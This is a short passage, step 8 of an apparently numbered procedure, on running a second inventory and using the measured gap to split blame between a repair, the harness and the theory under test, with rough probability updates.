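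8. **Run the second inventory and divide the blame.** A gap of 1.3 supports the repair, and the first failure then counts against the answer scale. A gap of 0.4 refutes the repair. If the other parts of the harness have passed their checks, the researcher can put trust in it back at 0.9. A false theory would rarely land in so narrow a range, so its chance of failing is about 0.95. With the other figures unchanged, the theory that predicted the gap falls from 0.5 to about 0.10.
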